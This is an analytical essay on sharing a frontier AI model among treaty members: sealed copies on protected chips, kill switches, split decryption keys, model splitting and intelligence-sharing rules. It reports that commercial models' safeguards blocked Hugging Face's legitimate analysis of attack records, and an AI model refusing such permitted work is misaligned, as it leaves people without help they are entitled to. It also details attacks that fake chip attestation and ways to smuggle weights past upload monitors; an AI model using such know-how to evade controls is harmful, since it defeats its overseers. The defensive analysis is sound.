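Staff at the member's data centre can see the encrypted file, how much power the server uses, and when and how much data goes in and out. If the seal holds, they can't read the weights, the questions or the answers. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's timing and profiling tools stop giving usable results when the chip is in protected mode, because precise measurements could reveal what it is processing. Local engineers will therefore have trouble finding out why a sealed copy is running slowly.

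The custodian sees less of how a member uses the model than it would with remote access. If the approved software sends no records to the custodian, a member can use the model to look for flaws in its own power grid without revealing them. The member can identify the running software from its fingerprint, but it can confirm that the software sends no records only if its experts may read the code. The custodian might object that the code contains research secrets.

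Keeping members' requests private makes it harder for the custodian to find misuse. The custodian can build classifiers and usage limits into the approved software, but it can't study suspicious requests afterwards unless the members agree to send them. It also can't see whether a member is saving millions of answers to train another model, though the software could count the answers and stop at an agreed number.

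### Who can switch it off

The host can always stop the copy by cutting the power. Confidential computing doesn't protect against this, and *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting large AI models, doesn't cover deliberate interruptions of service. A member that relies on a sealed copy in a neighbour's data centre therefore depends on that neighbour to keep it running.

The custodian controls each copy through its key. Once a server has the key, the copy can run without the custodian until the server restarts, which clears the key from memory, and the server has to request it again. To switch a copy off sooner, the custodian would need to build an expiry date into the approved software, which would erase the key unless the custodian renewed its permission in time. If a member removed the expiry date, the software's fingerprint would change and the server would not receive the key. The software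 would also need a clock that the operator can't set back.

A longer permission better protects the member if the custodian stops renewing it. Suppose the custodian had renewed a 30-day permission every day until the American order of 12 June 2026. The controls lasted 18 days, so a sealed copy would have kept running throughout, as long as its servers didn't restart. A seven-day permission would have run out around 19 June. But under the 30-day permission, a member that started to misuse its copy could also continue for up to 30 days, so the custodian would want a shorter permission than the member would.

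A power cut during such a dispute would end the service, because the restarted servers would need the key again. Members could prevent this by running their own key service, with the key split among several governments. Even then, the signatures trace back to Intel and Nvidia, two American companies. If the key service relies on them to confirm that a chip is genuine, Washington could disrupt it without ordering the custodian to do anything.

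### How much speed it costs

Published measurements of the speed lost to protection range from about 1% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 chips. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and about 3% on eight. With standard software, losses reached 30 to 40%. On a single chip, changes to the software and its settings cut the loss from 35–39% to under 1%.

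Most of that difference comes from the encrypted channel that carries instructions from the processor to the AI chip, which adds about 12 millionths of a second to each instruction. In one test, the calculation itself ran at normal speed, but each step of writing text needed about 181 instructions and took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the researchers bundled the instructions into one, the step took only 4% longer than without protection.

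Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from a low figure. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger slowdown on an Nvidia H100, an older chip, which they rented from Google. Without protection, the chip produced 17.7% more text with a small model and 21.1% more with a larger one. With protection on, the first word of an answer took 22 to 28% longer to appear. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

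To do the work of 100 ordinary servers, a member would need about 103 sealed ones at the 3% slowdown Asad and Grunseid found, or 118 to 121 at the slowdowns Wang and colleagues measured. A joint project would write its own approved software, so it could probably get close to the lower figure after some work. A server with eight B200 chips has 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Asad and Grunseid didn't test models spread over several servers, but a model of that size wouldn't need to be. Members that wanted to fine-tune their copies would face a slowdown larger than 3%, since training on eight protected chips was 10 to 13% slower.

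### Attacks on the protection in 2025 and 2026

Neither team tested whether the protection works. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats it on recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server to attach a device that records traffic between the processor and its memory. The parts cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*.

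The researchers used the recordings to work out the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. The researchers showed that this also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor. This would be the worst outcome for a joint project, because the custodian's key service would accept the signature as valid and send the model's decryption key to a computer whose owner could read everything. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of the attack being used outside research, and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

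AMD and Intel don't plan to fix this weakness. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the product is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists the affected processors, including the Xeon 6 family. The server that Asad and Grunseid tested uses Xeon 6 processors, so for now it runs with little slowdown but has a known weakness.

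Breaking a chip's protections doesn't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. A custodian could refuse to send keys to Milan, which is an older generation, but AMD presumably thought that secret was safe too, and a project can't know which current chip will be broken next.

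### When the host owns the building

Intel and AMD can reasonably exclude physical attacks from their threat models when a customer rents from a cloud company, because the company guards its building and would lose its business if its staff tampered with the servers. With a sealed copy, the custodian has to worry about the government that owns the building. That government decides who enters, can buy identical chips to practise on, and needs only one attack to succeed. It may also have a national laboratory that can do far more than a university team with $1,000 of equipment.

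*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. It discusses one remedy, an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. The researchers think a device of this general kind could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. They also argue that physical access can often make up for weak technology. In a member's data centre, that would mean inspectors and cameras.

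The custodian could make an attack harder by registering every chip before delivery and sending keys only to registered chips, so a member could not use a signing key taken from a chip bought elsewhere. It could also treat an unexplained shutdown as a possible break-in and inspect the server before sending the key again. These measures would catch a careless attacker, but a government that planned an attack for a year and staged a plausible power cut might get past them. Many governments would also resent foreign inspectors in a building that handles their ministries' work.

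A seal still makes the weights harder for a dishonest member to steal. One official with access to a full copy can duplicate the weights with a single command, perhaps without their government knowing, whereas taking them from a sealed copy requires opening a server and extracting a key, in clear breach of the treaty. The seal therefore protects well against careless staff and most hackers. It protects poorly against a host government that has decided to take the weights, so the other members have to judge how likely that is.

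### Limits on outgoing data

A hacker who gets past the seal still has to move the model weights, a very large file, out of the building. Anthropic therefore limits outgoing traffic and watches for unusual amounts of it. It says it aims to set the limit low enough that a hacker would probably be caught before the transfer finished.

The file for the model with 1.05 trillion parameters is about 1 terabyte (1,050 gigabytes). Transferring it takes about 23 hours at 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a household broadband connection. At 1 megabyte a second it takes about 12 days, which gives the security staff much longer to notice.

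The limit can't be lower than the service's own traffic. If a ministry has 50,000 staff who each get 20 answers of 500 words a day, then at six bytes a word the service sends 3 gigabytes a day. A thief who had the whole channel would need 350 days to copy the weights at that rate. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a typical user of a text service gets ten pages a day, or 5,000 words. A national service with 20 million such users would send 600 gigabytes a day, more than half the size of the weights. A limit set at that level would let the weights out in 42 hours, and the real limit would have to be higher to handle the busiest hours or to carry images and speech.

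Compression makes the weights easier to steal because there is less data to copy. Brown and colleagues shrank model weights 16-fold with little loss of ability, and estimate that up to 100-fold is possible. Those figures are for files with two bytes per parameter, so a file with one byte per parameter would shrink 8 to 50 times. The thief has to repair the compressed model with some further training, but this costs far less than training a new one. The 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The higher figures are estimated from how closely compressed weights match the originals, and they did not test what the restored model can do at those levels. The last column of the table is therefore much less certain than the one before it.

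| Outgoing limit | Whole file (1,050 GB) | Compressed to 131 GB | Compressed to 21 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours | 3 hours | 28 minutes |
| 600 GB a day (national service) | 42 hours | 5 hours | 50 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 GB a day (one ministry) | 350 days | 44 days | 7 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole channel. If monitors reject anything that doesn't look like an ordinary answer, the thief has to hide the data inside real answers and can use only a small part of the traffic. At 1% of the national service's traffic, or 6 gigabytes a day, stealing the whole file would take 175 days, the 131-gigabyte version 22 days and the smallest version 3.5 days. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 5%, the theft of the whole file would almost certainly fail,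 but the 22-day theft would succeed about a third of the time and the 3.5-day theft 84% of the time.

The custodian can also compress the answers it sends out. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes placing a weaker model, whose theft the project could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts the text of each answer, and the strong model sends only the corrections. The author thinks a 100-fold reduction is plausible but is very unsure of it. With that reduction, the national service would need to send only 6 gigabytes a day, and a thief using the whole channel would need 175 days to copy out the uncompressed weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) goes further and suggests that the strongest models should only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

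Limits on how much data can leave a site depend on who controls the cables. Redwood Research describes a building with one entrance, thick concrete walls, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff who work in groups of five and watch each other. It gives a 25% chance that data limits could cheaply stop every thief who hasn't beaten the physical security. In a member country, the host government hires the guards and could carry the weights out on a drive. Data limits there protect against outside hackers, which the host also wants, but they don't restrain the host.

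The custodian could guard against a dishonest host by hiding a different pattern, called a forensic watermark, in the weights of each member's copy. The pattern would then show where a leaked copy came from. Brown and colleagues found watermarks cheap and reasonably hard to remove. Watermarks can't prevent a leak, but they might deter a government that expected to be identified.

### Compared with remote access

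Members would have good reason to prefer a sealed copy. It would keep running if a cable were cut or the custodian's data centre failed, and the questions they asked it would stay in the country. They would also have some time to negotiate if the custodian's government turned against them, as long as the copy's permission to run hadn't expired.

Member countries still wouldn't decide what the model may do. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use commercial models to analyse the records of an attack on its own systems. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained malicious code, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The security team used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A sealed copy would also have blocked the requests, since its safeguards are part of the approved software. The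 custodian could approve a less restricted version for certain users, such as a national cybersecurity agency, but the member would still have to ask for it.

Remote access carries less proliferation risk than sealed copies. Like full copies, sealed copies add sites to attack, and the owner of each site might try to steal the weights. The copies would probably also run on the same few types of chip, so one new attack could threaten all of them. The custodian could then stop renewing its permissions, but that would protect only the copies that nobody had yet opened.

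## Splitting the decryption keys among members

A sealed copy starts only after someone sends it a key. If the custodian alone holds that key, whichever government can give the custodian orders controls every copy. Members could instead split the key into shares and require several governments to combine theirs before anyone can read the weights. MacAskill wants this arrangement for the nine founding members of his proposed project. The mathematics of key splitting is old and reliable, but it protects a stored file much better than a model in use.

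### How to split a number

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method needs only one number per person.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the secret picks a random number, here 3, and works out 5 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so after 10 the count starts again at 0.

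| Member | *x* | 5 + 3*x* | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 14 | 3 |

A and B recover the secret by following the line backwards. Going from 8 to 0 on this clock means adding 3, so the line rises by 3 at each step, and one step back from A's 8 is 5. A and C find a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get the same answer. B and C also find a rise of 3 per step, and two steps back from B's 0 is −6, which is 5 on the clock.

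A knows only that the secret and the random number add up to 8 modulo 11. The secret could be 0 with a random number of 8, or 1 with 7, or 9 with 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one random number, and all are equally likely, so A has learned nothing about the secret. With ordinary arithmetic, B's share would be 11, and B could tell that the secret is odd because the share is the secret plus twice a whole number.

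To require six members instead of two, the project would replace the line with a curve that has five random numbers in its equation, because it takes six points to determine such a curve. A real key is a number of up to 78 digits, and each share is about as long. The custodian would encrypt the terabyte of weights once and split only the key, because splitting the weights this way would require every member to store about a terabyte.

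### Six of nine founders

Under the plan Forethought published, the weights would unlock only if two thirds of the founding members agreed, provided this is technically feasible. MacAskill names Shamir's secret sharing as one way to split the key among them. With nine founders, six would have to agree and any four could block. If four lost their shares, nobody could unlock the encrypted file again. The Five Eyes countries would be one short of six, and the other four founders, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could block if they acted together.

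The keys would give the eight smaller founders far more weight than their votes do. Each would have just under 2% of the votes on average but hold one of the nine key shares, the same as the United States with its 52% of the votes.

| | Votes plus founders' consent (MacAskill's summary) | Votes alone (his draft treaty) | Key shares, six of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the US act alone? | No | Yes, if no other country has bought any of the 23% on sale | No |
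| Can the US block alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can four smaller founders block? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the other eight act without the US? | No | No | Yes |

The United States would probably object to a scheme that let its allies unlock the model without it. Shamir's method can meet that objection by giving an important holder several shares. For example, the United States could hold 4 of 12 shares and the other eight founders one each, with a threshold of 9. The United States would then need five other founders to unlock the model, and the other eight would be one share short without it. But the United States could also keep every ally out of the stored copies by refusing to use its shares.

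The draft treaty gives smaller founders much less than the summary does, because major decisions need only two thirds of the votes and not the founders' consent. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States could hold that majority alone from the first day, since the project sells the 23% in stages. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could vote away any protection the others had won. The draft has no clause on keys or kill switches. A founder that joined for its key share would need the treaty to fix the threshold and to require the founders' consent to change it.

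### Losing shares

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel its election because one of three trustees lost his part of the key to the votes, and the system needed all three parts. According to Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the association is repeating the election with a rule that any two of the three trustees can decrypt the result. Under the new rule, the votes can still be counted if one trustee loses a part, but two trustees could also secretly decrypt votes together, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

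Requiring six of the nine shares is a better compromise. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of a lockout, which takes four lost shares, would be about 1 in 1,600. If all nine shares were required, it would be 37%. A thief with an independent 5% chance of stealing each share would get the necessary six about once in 870,000 attempts. These figures cover accidents and theft but not political disputes. If four governments fell out with Washington at the same time, they would withhold their shares and block decryption.

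A thief could also collect shares over the years. To prevent this, Shamir suggests drawing a new curve through the same secret from time to time and handing out new shares, which don't combine with the old ones.

The internet already depends on split keys. One key signs the top level of the domain name system, which turns names into addresses, so that computers can check the addresses are genuine. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a security device generates the key that protects the signing key's backups and exports it in seven shares, any five of which can restore it. The holders must come from separate organisations with no ties to the operator, and each proves once a year that they still have their share. A second group of seven officers controls routine use, and three of them must stay in the room while the signing device is active. IANA's *Trusted Community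 Representatives* lists past officers and share holders from Brazil, Canada, Nepal and the United States, among other countries.

A joint project could adopt most of this, including the supervised ceremony at which the device creates the key. The ceremony matters because whoever splits a key can see all of it and could keep a copy.

### The problem of a running model

The internet's signing key is used for a few minutes at a ceremony, never leaves the device in readable form, and then goes back into a safe. A model's weights, however, must stay in the memory of many servers for as long as the model is answering questions. During training, the weights are also in memory for weeks or months before there is a finished file to encrypt.

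The main objection to relying on key shares is that the weights are already decrypted while the model is running. MacAskill proposes key shares in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. By then the American half of the computers would presumably be running the model, so a government that seized them wouldn't need anyone's key share to get the weights.

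Split keys would still protect backups, copies in transit and copies at sites that aren't yet running. They also suit rare decisions, such as opening a new data centre or giving a laboratory the version without safeguards, because governments could hold a ceremony to combine their shares each time. They couldn't do this whenever a server restarts, so each founder would need a machine that sends its share automatically until its government tells it to stop.

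### Protected chips, more sites and kill switches

One reply to the objection is to combine shared keys with the protected chips used for sealed copies. Each founder's machine would check a chip's attestation and send its share in a form only that chip could open. The chip would assemble the key from six shares in its isolated memory, so nobody would see it. If the permission to run expired every few days, four governments could shut down every copy by withholding their shares.

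All of this works only if the government that controls the building cannot extract the chip's secrets, and published attacks have defeated current chips with cheap equipment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a stronger device, a "secure weight module" that would hold and run the weights in tamper-resistant hardware and could support agreements between several governments. Engineers still have to design and build it, and its proponents don't regard it as a complete solution. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called the use of protected chips for shared control hypothetical and asked for demonstrations.

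If the project had data centres in several countries, the other founders could keep running the model on their own soil after a takeover, so the defector would have a copy but not the only one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping the weights in a few places, with security against insiders that another party can check. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is aimed at RAND's highest level of security, requires the isolated area that holds the weights to lie within a single facility and have no direct network link to another. Each country's site would therefore need its own complete copy. Two or three sites, with at least one outside the United States, would be a reasonable compromise.

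MacAskill's other safeguard is a kill switch that every founder's leaders could use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes hardware that can shut down large clusters remotely among its proposals for limiting AI training, but acknowledges that not all such mechanisms are ready to use. A kill switch would not stop a copy of the weights already moved to other machines, and the United States has more of those than anyone else. The host could also block a shutdown by cutting the line that carries the signal. A switch that shuts the site down when a regular signal fails to arrive would prevent this, but it would also stop the service whenever a cable broke.

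MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could use the switch alone. If so, and each of the nine had a 2% chance a year of using it by mistake, in anger or because of a hacker, the chance of an unwanted shutdown would be 17% a year. He concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. A defecting host would lose part of its computing power but keep the model.

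### Splitting the model itself

The project could instead give each member a different piece of the model, so that nobody ever has all the weights. The idea comes from *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, Alice holds a network's first layer and Bob holds the rest, so neither can use or train the model without the other. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the output to Bob, who finishes the calculation. In training, Bob also sends corrections back so that Alice can update her layer.

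The protection depends on how hard it is to rebuild the missing piece. To measure this, the researchers trained networks to recognise images or play video games, reset one part to random values and counted how much training restored the original performance. Two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed about 40% as much training as they had originally. Recovering most of the performance often took much less, especially for ResNet50, which has connections that skip over layers, as today's language models do. The amount of retraining depended on the position of the missing weights and hardly at all on their number.

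Game-playing networks were harder to repair because a thief has to rediscover good play from scratch. Repair became much easier when the thief had a record of the trained network's games, and a host that had served the model for months would have plenty of such records.

Martic and colleagues warn that the 40% figure is an upper limit, since they tried only a few ways of retraining. Even if the figure held for frontier models, it would deter a company more than a government. A thief would still save $60 billion on a training run that cost $100 billion. Compression experiments by Brown and colleagues, in which a little further training repaired badly damaged weights, also suggest that rebuilding might be cheap.

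Splitting the model's layers among nine founders would also slow it down, because every token (the word or part of a word that a model writes at each step) would have to travel around all nine. A circuit of their capitals is roughly 40,000 kilometres, which takes light in a cable at least 0.2 seconds. A 500-word answer has about 670 tokens, so the delay alone would exceed two minutes. With one holder in Washington and one in London, the delay would be about 40 seconds for the same answer.

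Splitting the model into nine separate pieces would also let any one founder block its use. A six-of-nine rule would avoid this, but it would need the same arrangement as the scientists' padlocks. The project would have to cut the model into 126 parts and give each founder 56 of them. Every founder would then hold 44% of the weights, and any five together would lack only one part, less than 1% of the model. Five governments might easily replace the missing part.

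### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation lets the holders run the model without reassembling it. For example, they can add two secrets using only their shares. In the earlier example, the shares of 5 were 8, 0 and 3. A second secret, 4, can be split with the line 4 + *x*, which gives the shares 5, 6 and 7. Each member adds their own two shares, modulo 11, to get 2, 6 and 10. These are shares of 9 on the line 9 + 4*x*, so any two members can recover the 9 without anyone having seen the 5 or the 4. Multiplication is harder because the members have to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token.

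In 2018 Martic and colleagues estimated that secure multi-party computation requires more than 24 times as much calculation for each multiplication, as well as heavy network traffic. Homomorphic encryption, in which one computer works directly on encrypted numbers, requires more than 1,000 times as much. They therefore ruled out both methods for training large networks.

The methods have improved since, but they remain far from practical for a frontier model. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the PUMA system was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way, at about five minutes per token. At that speed a 500-word answer takes 56 hours, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 140 times larger. The test also assumed that its three participants would follow the rules, which is a strong assumption for governments that split a key because they don't trust each other.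 *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes per token for a rival system on ordinary processors, and compares both systems with protected chips, which slow a model by less than 7%.

Smaller models run much faster. With one graphics processor for each of two parties, *FuseFSS* (2026) processed 128 tokens through BERT-large, a language model from 2018, in about three seconds. The run needed 37 gigabytes of key material prepared beforehand, and the parties exchanged 2.4 gigabytes. Adding members would slow the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), the time to run a tiny neural network rose from 72 milliseconds with two parties to 268 with five, excluding network delay.

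Members could already use threshold cryptography, in which several key holders jointly decrypt a file or sign an order without assembling the full key on any machine. This avoids one weakness of Shamir's scheme, which requires reassembling the key before it can be used. However, the decrypted weights would still be readable on the computers that use them.

### Dual consent for nuclear weapons

Governments have shared control of a dangerous system on allied soil before. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles. The Royal Air Force operated them, but the warheads stayed in American custody, and a 1958 agreement between the two governments made launching a joint decision. Each missile needed both a British officer's key to start the launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

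The United States later enforced its half of the arrangement with locks on the weapons. American inspectors had found weak security for warheads at allied bases, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. Allied pilots would drop some of the American bombs in Europe. Their governments can refuse to fly the mission, and the pilots can't arm the bombs without an American code.

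A data centre in an allied country could work like the Thor missile bases. The host would control the building and the custodian would hold part of the key, so neither could start the model alone. But the officers who turned the Thor keys were agreeing to a single launch, while two governments that start a model are agreeing to months of use for purposes they can't list in advance. Either government could copy the weights in that time if the chips' protection failed. The copied weights could then be used and copied again, whereas someone who stole a bomb with a coded lock would have only one bomb and would have to take it apart and rebuild it before using it.

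Britain's consent also covered only the missiles in Britain, and the United States had many others that it could fire without asking. Similarly, a founder's key share gives it a say only over copies encrypted with that key, not over a copy the host has made for itself.

American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common in 1983 without a British key. Britain could have had one if it had bought the missiles, but Margaret Thatcher's government chose not to pay for them and relied on a 1952 understanding that the use of the bases would be a joint decision. Critics doubted that the understanding would hold in a crisis. Smaller founders of an AI project would face a similar choice between paying for a physical control and trusting a promise, but MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't yet include such a promise.

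## How the Five Eyes countries mark what each partner may see

Split keys can protect a file of weights but can't stop an engineer from explaining a training method, so a joint project also needs rules on who may learn its research secrets. Intelligence agencies have decades of experience with such rules. The best-known system belongs to the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Their partnership grew out of spying arrangements in the Second World War, according to Lawfare's *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*.

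Most of the published rules are American and come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The main directives date from 2012 and 2013, but ODNI did not release the one on foreign sharing until October 2015 (Aftergood 2015, *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*).

### A secrecy level and a separate list of readers

An American intelligence document carries two kinds of label. The secrecy level (confidential, secret or top secret) shows how much a leak would damage national security, and the releasability marking shows which countries may receive the document. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) describes such markings as "in addition to and separate from" the secrecy levels. A top-secret report may therefore be open to all five partners while a confidential one is closed to all foreigners,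 whatever their clearance.

| Marking | What it means |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign government, organisation or citizen may have the information in any form unless the originator agrees |
| REL TO, with a list of countries | The listed countries may have a copy, and any other country needs the originator's consent |
| DISPLAY ONLY, with a list of countries | The listed countries may see or hear the information but not keep a copy |
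| RELIDO | The originator leaves the decision to a disclosure official |
| ORCON | Recipients need the originator's permission to pass the information beyond its first distribution |
| Foreign government information | Another government supplied it, and it needs at least the protection that government requires |

ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* makes NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) the strictest of the release markings. A training pamphlet from the US Department of Defense says the marking also excludes immigrants who are not citizens. A joint project that used NOFORN would have to keep some of its own researchers from seeing the marked findings, much as the American order of June 2026 shut out Anthropic's foreign staff.

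ODNI also distinguishes disclosure, which means showing someone information, from release, which means giving them a copy to keep. Remote access to a model is similar to disclosure, and a full copy is similar to release. Disclosure without release protects weights better than ideas, because someone who has seen a training method on a screen can remember it.

### One report's route to an ally

Suppose an informant tells an American agency that a criminal group plans to attack the software that runs container ports. The agency's analyst writes three paragraphs. The first describes the planned attack, and the analyst marks it secret and releasable to the five partners. The second repeats what the informant heard at the group's meetings. Those details could identify the informant, so the analyst marks it top secret, NOFORN and ORCON. The third summarises a British assessment of the group, so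 it needs at least the protection Britain requires.

The whole report takes the highest secrecy level and the strictest release marking of any paragraph, which makes it top secret and NOFORN. Canada can't see the report, although it could see the first paragraph on its own. ODNI therefore tells authors to use the least restrictive marking that is sufficient, and to separate details about the source from the substance of the report.

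An American official who wants to warn Canada asks the originating agency for permission. A foreign disclosure officer, who has delegated authority over such requests, makes the decision. Under ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, the officer has to expect an identifiable benefit to the United States, such as information in return. Canada must be able and willing to protect the report about as well as the United States does, use it only for the stated purpose and keep it from third countries. The officer can't release the British paragraph without Britain's consent. Giving Canada intelligence about Canada itself would usually need approval from the Director of National Intelligence.

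ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* generally allows agencies seven working days to answer a routine request. An agency that refuses must give written reasons, and the requesting official can suggest different wording. The Director settles disputes that the agencies can't. These steps all take place inside the American government, and the directive gives Canada no right to appeal. Members that had paid for a joint project's research would probably expect more.

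The agency can also write a tearline, a version of a report that gives its substance without its sources, methods or operational details. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires the tearline's facts and judgments to be consistent with the original. Most ORCON reports about threats must come with a tearline. An agency generally has seven days to respond to a request for one, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

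In this example, the tearline might name the software and the month of the expected attack. Canada could protect its ports without learning that the informant exists, but it would have trouble judging how far to trust the warning. For some unconfirmed warnings about threats inside the United States, ODNI requires agencies to state in the tearline whether the source is potentially credible or of undetermined credibility. Partners in a joint AI project would have the same trouble judging a safety finding shared without the experiments behind it.

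Canada might then want to warn the Netherlands, whose ports use the same software. If the tearline is releasable only to the five partners, Canada has to ask the originator first. American agencies must also ask the originator before passing on a report marked ORCON, under separate ODNI guidance also titled *Application of Dissemination Controls*. The originator should review a request within three days and normally decide within seven, or within 24 hours if the request is urgent. Recipients also need permission to use an ORCON report for an investigation, an operation or legal action.

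A routine request that used all the time allowed at each of the three stages would take about three weeks. A training method that stays valuable for several months would lose little of its value in that time. A fault in software used at every data centre is more urgent and would need something like the 24-hour rule.

### Why officials mark too much as NOFORN

Agencies have worried about these controls for about as long as they have existed. A declassified CIA memo, *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking*, describes ORCON as a "special concern" since the rule took effect in October 1975. During the Iraq war, British and Australian officers in allied command centres couldn't get the intelligence they needed to do their jobs, according to a Telegraph report reprinted by DefenceTalk as *US keeps intelligence secret from British* (2003). The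 report relied on one Australian's complaint, but an official review later found similar problems in another war.

The DoD Inspector General (2016), the watchdog of the US Department of Defense, examined how the United States shared information with its partners in the campaign against Islamic State. Disclosure officials said that many intelligence staff used NOFORN "as a default", which delayed the release of each marked document to partners. The department had no standard training on when to use the marking. Several times between June 2014 and June 2015, an operation started before there were rules for sharing information about it. An exception to the general disclosure policy needed a unanimous vote of an interagency committee.

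The Pentagon's policy office replied that the draft contained errors and that the inspectors had not interviewed its director for international security programmes. The Inspector General accepted some of the criticism and corrected the report. Much of the evidence came from interviews with disclosure officials, who had an interest in getting more staff and training. The coalition also included many countries outside the Five Eyes, so the report can't show how often the closest allies were kept waiting.

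Byman (2025), in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, warns that allies who see different intelligence may recognise dangers late and plan badly together, though he admits that these costs are hard to measure. Incentives help explain why officers still withhold too much. Byman notes that the system can punish individual officers harshly for sharing something by mistake. An officer who marks a harmless paragraph NOFORN takes no comparable risk. A joint project would create the same incentive if it punished leaks but never checked whether its staff were withholding too much.

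### Attempts at reform

The Pentagon's training pamphlet was an early attempt to correct the habit of using NOFORN by default, and tells staff that they have a "responsibility to provide" intelligence. ODNI's directives encourage recipients to challenge markings they think are wrong. Three years after ODNI issued them, the Inspector General found that staff still used NOFORN by default, so written instructions alone evidently weren't enough.

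Corbett and Danoy (2022), in *Beyond NOFORN*, go further and propose lifting the NOFORN restriction entirely for Five Eyes representatives who work inside American intelligence agencies. These representatives already have clearances and work next to the people who write the reports, so the added risk might be modest. An article in Lawfare also recommends using NOFORN less, but concedes that more sharing means more risk because Russian and Chinese intelligence agencies are skilled.

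The most recent official evidence comes from a related process, the release of American military technology to foreign buyers. *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that about 7,000 arms sales go through this process each year. One official estimated that over 70% continue earlier sales and are approved for that reason. New cases are harder. Six of ten organisations in a Pentagon survey had missed deadlines, and the Navy was 126 staff short for this work. Some disclosure officers lacked the clearance to learn why a request was stuck, so they couldn't explain the delay to the ally.

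For Ukraine, officials finished some reviews in weeks instead of the usual year, and others in hours. They did so by working overtime and postponing other countries' requests. Reviews can therefore go much faster when enough staff work on them, although State Department officials warned that hurrying could make the decisions less careful.

The Pentagon now tries to decide in advance which groups of countries may receive a given technology. It had finished 26 of its 33 planned reforms by May 2026 and expected to complete the rest by November. GAO's figures come largely from the department's own officials, and completing a reform doesn't prove that decisions are faster. Deciding in advance would suit a joint project because its members know from the start what kinds of findings to expect.

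### What AUKUS added

AUKUS, a 2021 pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, extends cooperation from intelligence reports to technology. Its main purpose is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, up to eight according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*. Its second part, Pillar 2, covers joint work on advanced technologies, including AI and hypersonic weapons. In 2024 the United States exempted Britain and Australia from many of its arms export licence requirements, though some sensitive technologies still need a licence.

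The British House of Commons Defence Committee found that Pillar 2 had made a "disappointing start". In its *8th Report* (2026), published in April, the committee asked the government to produce a plan within six months for the three countries to recognise each other's security clearances, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). The three countries have shared secrets for some eighty years, but they still had no general arrangement for accepting each other's vetting of staff on a joint technology programme.

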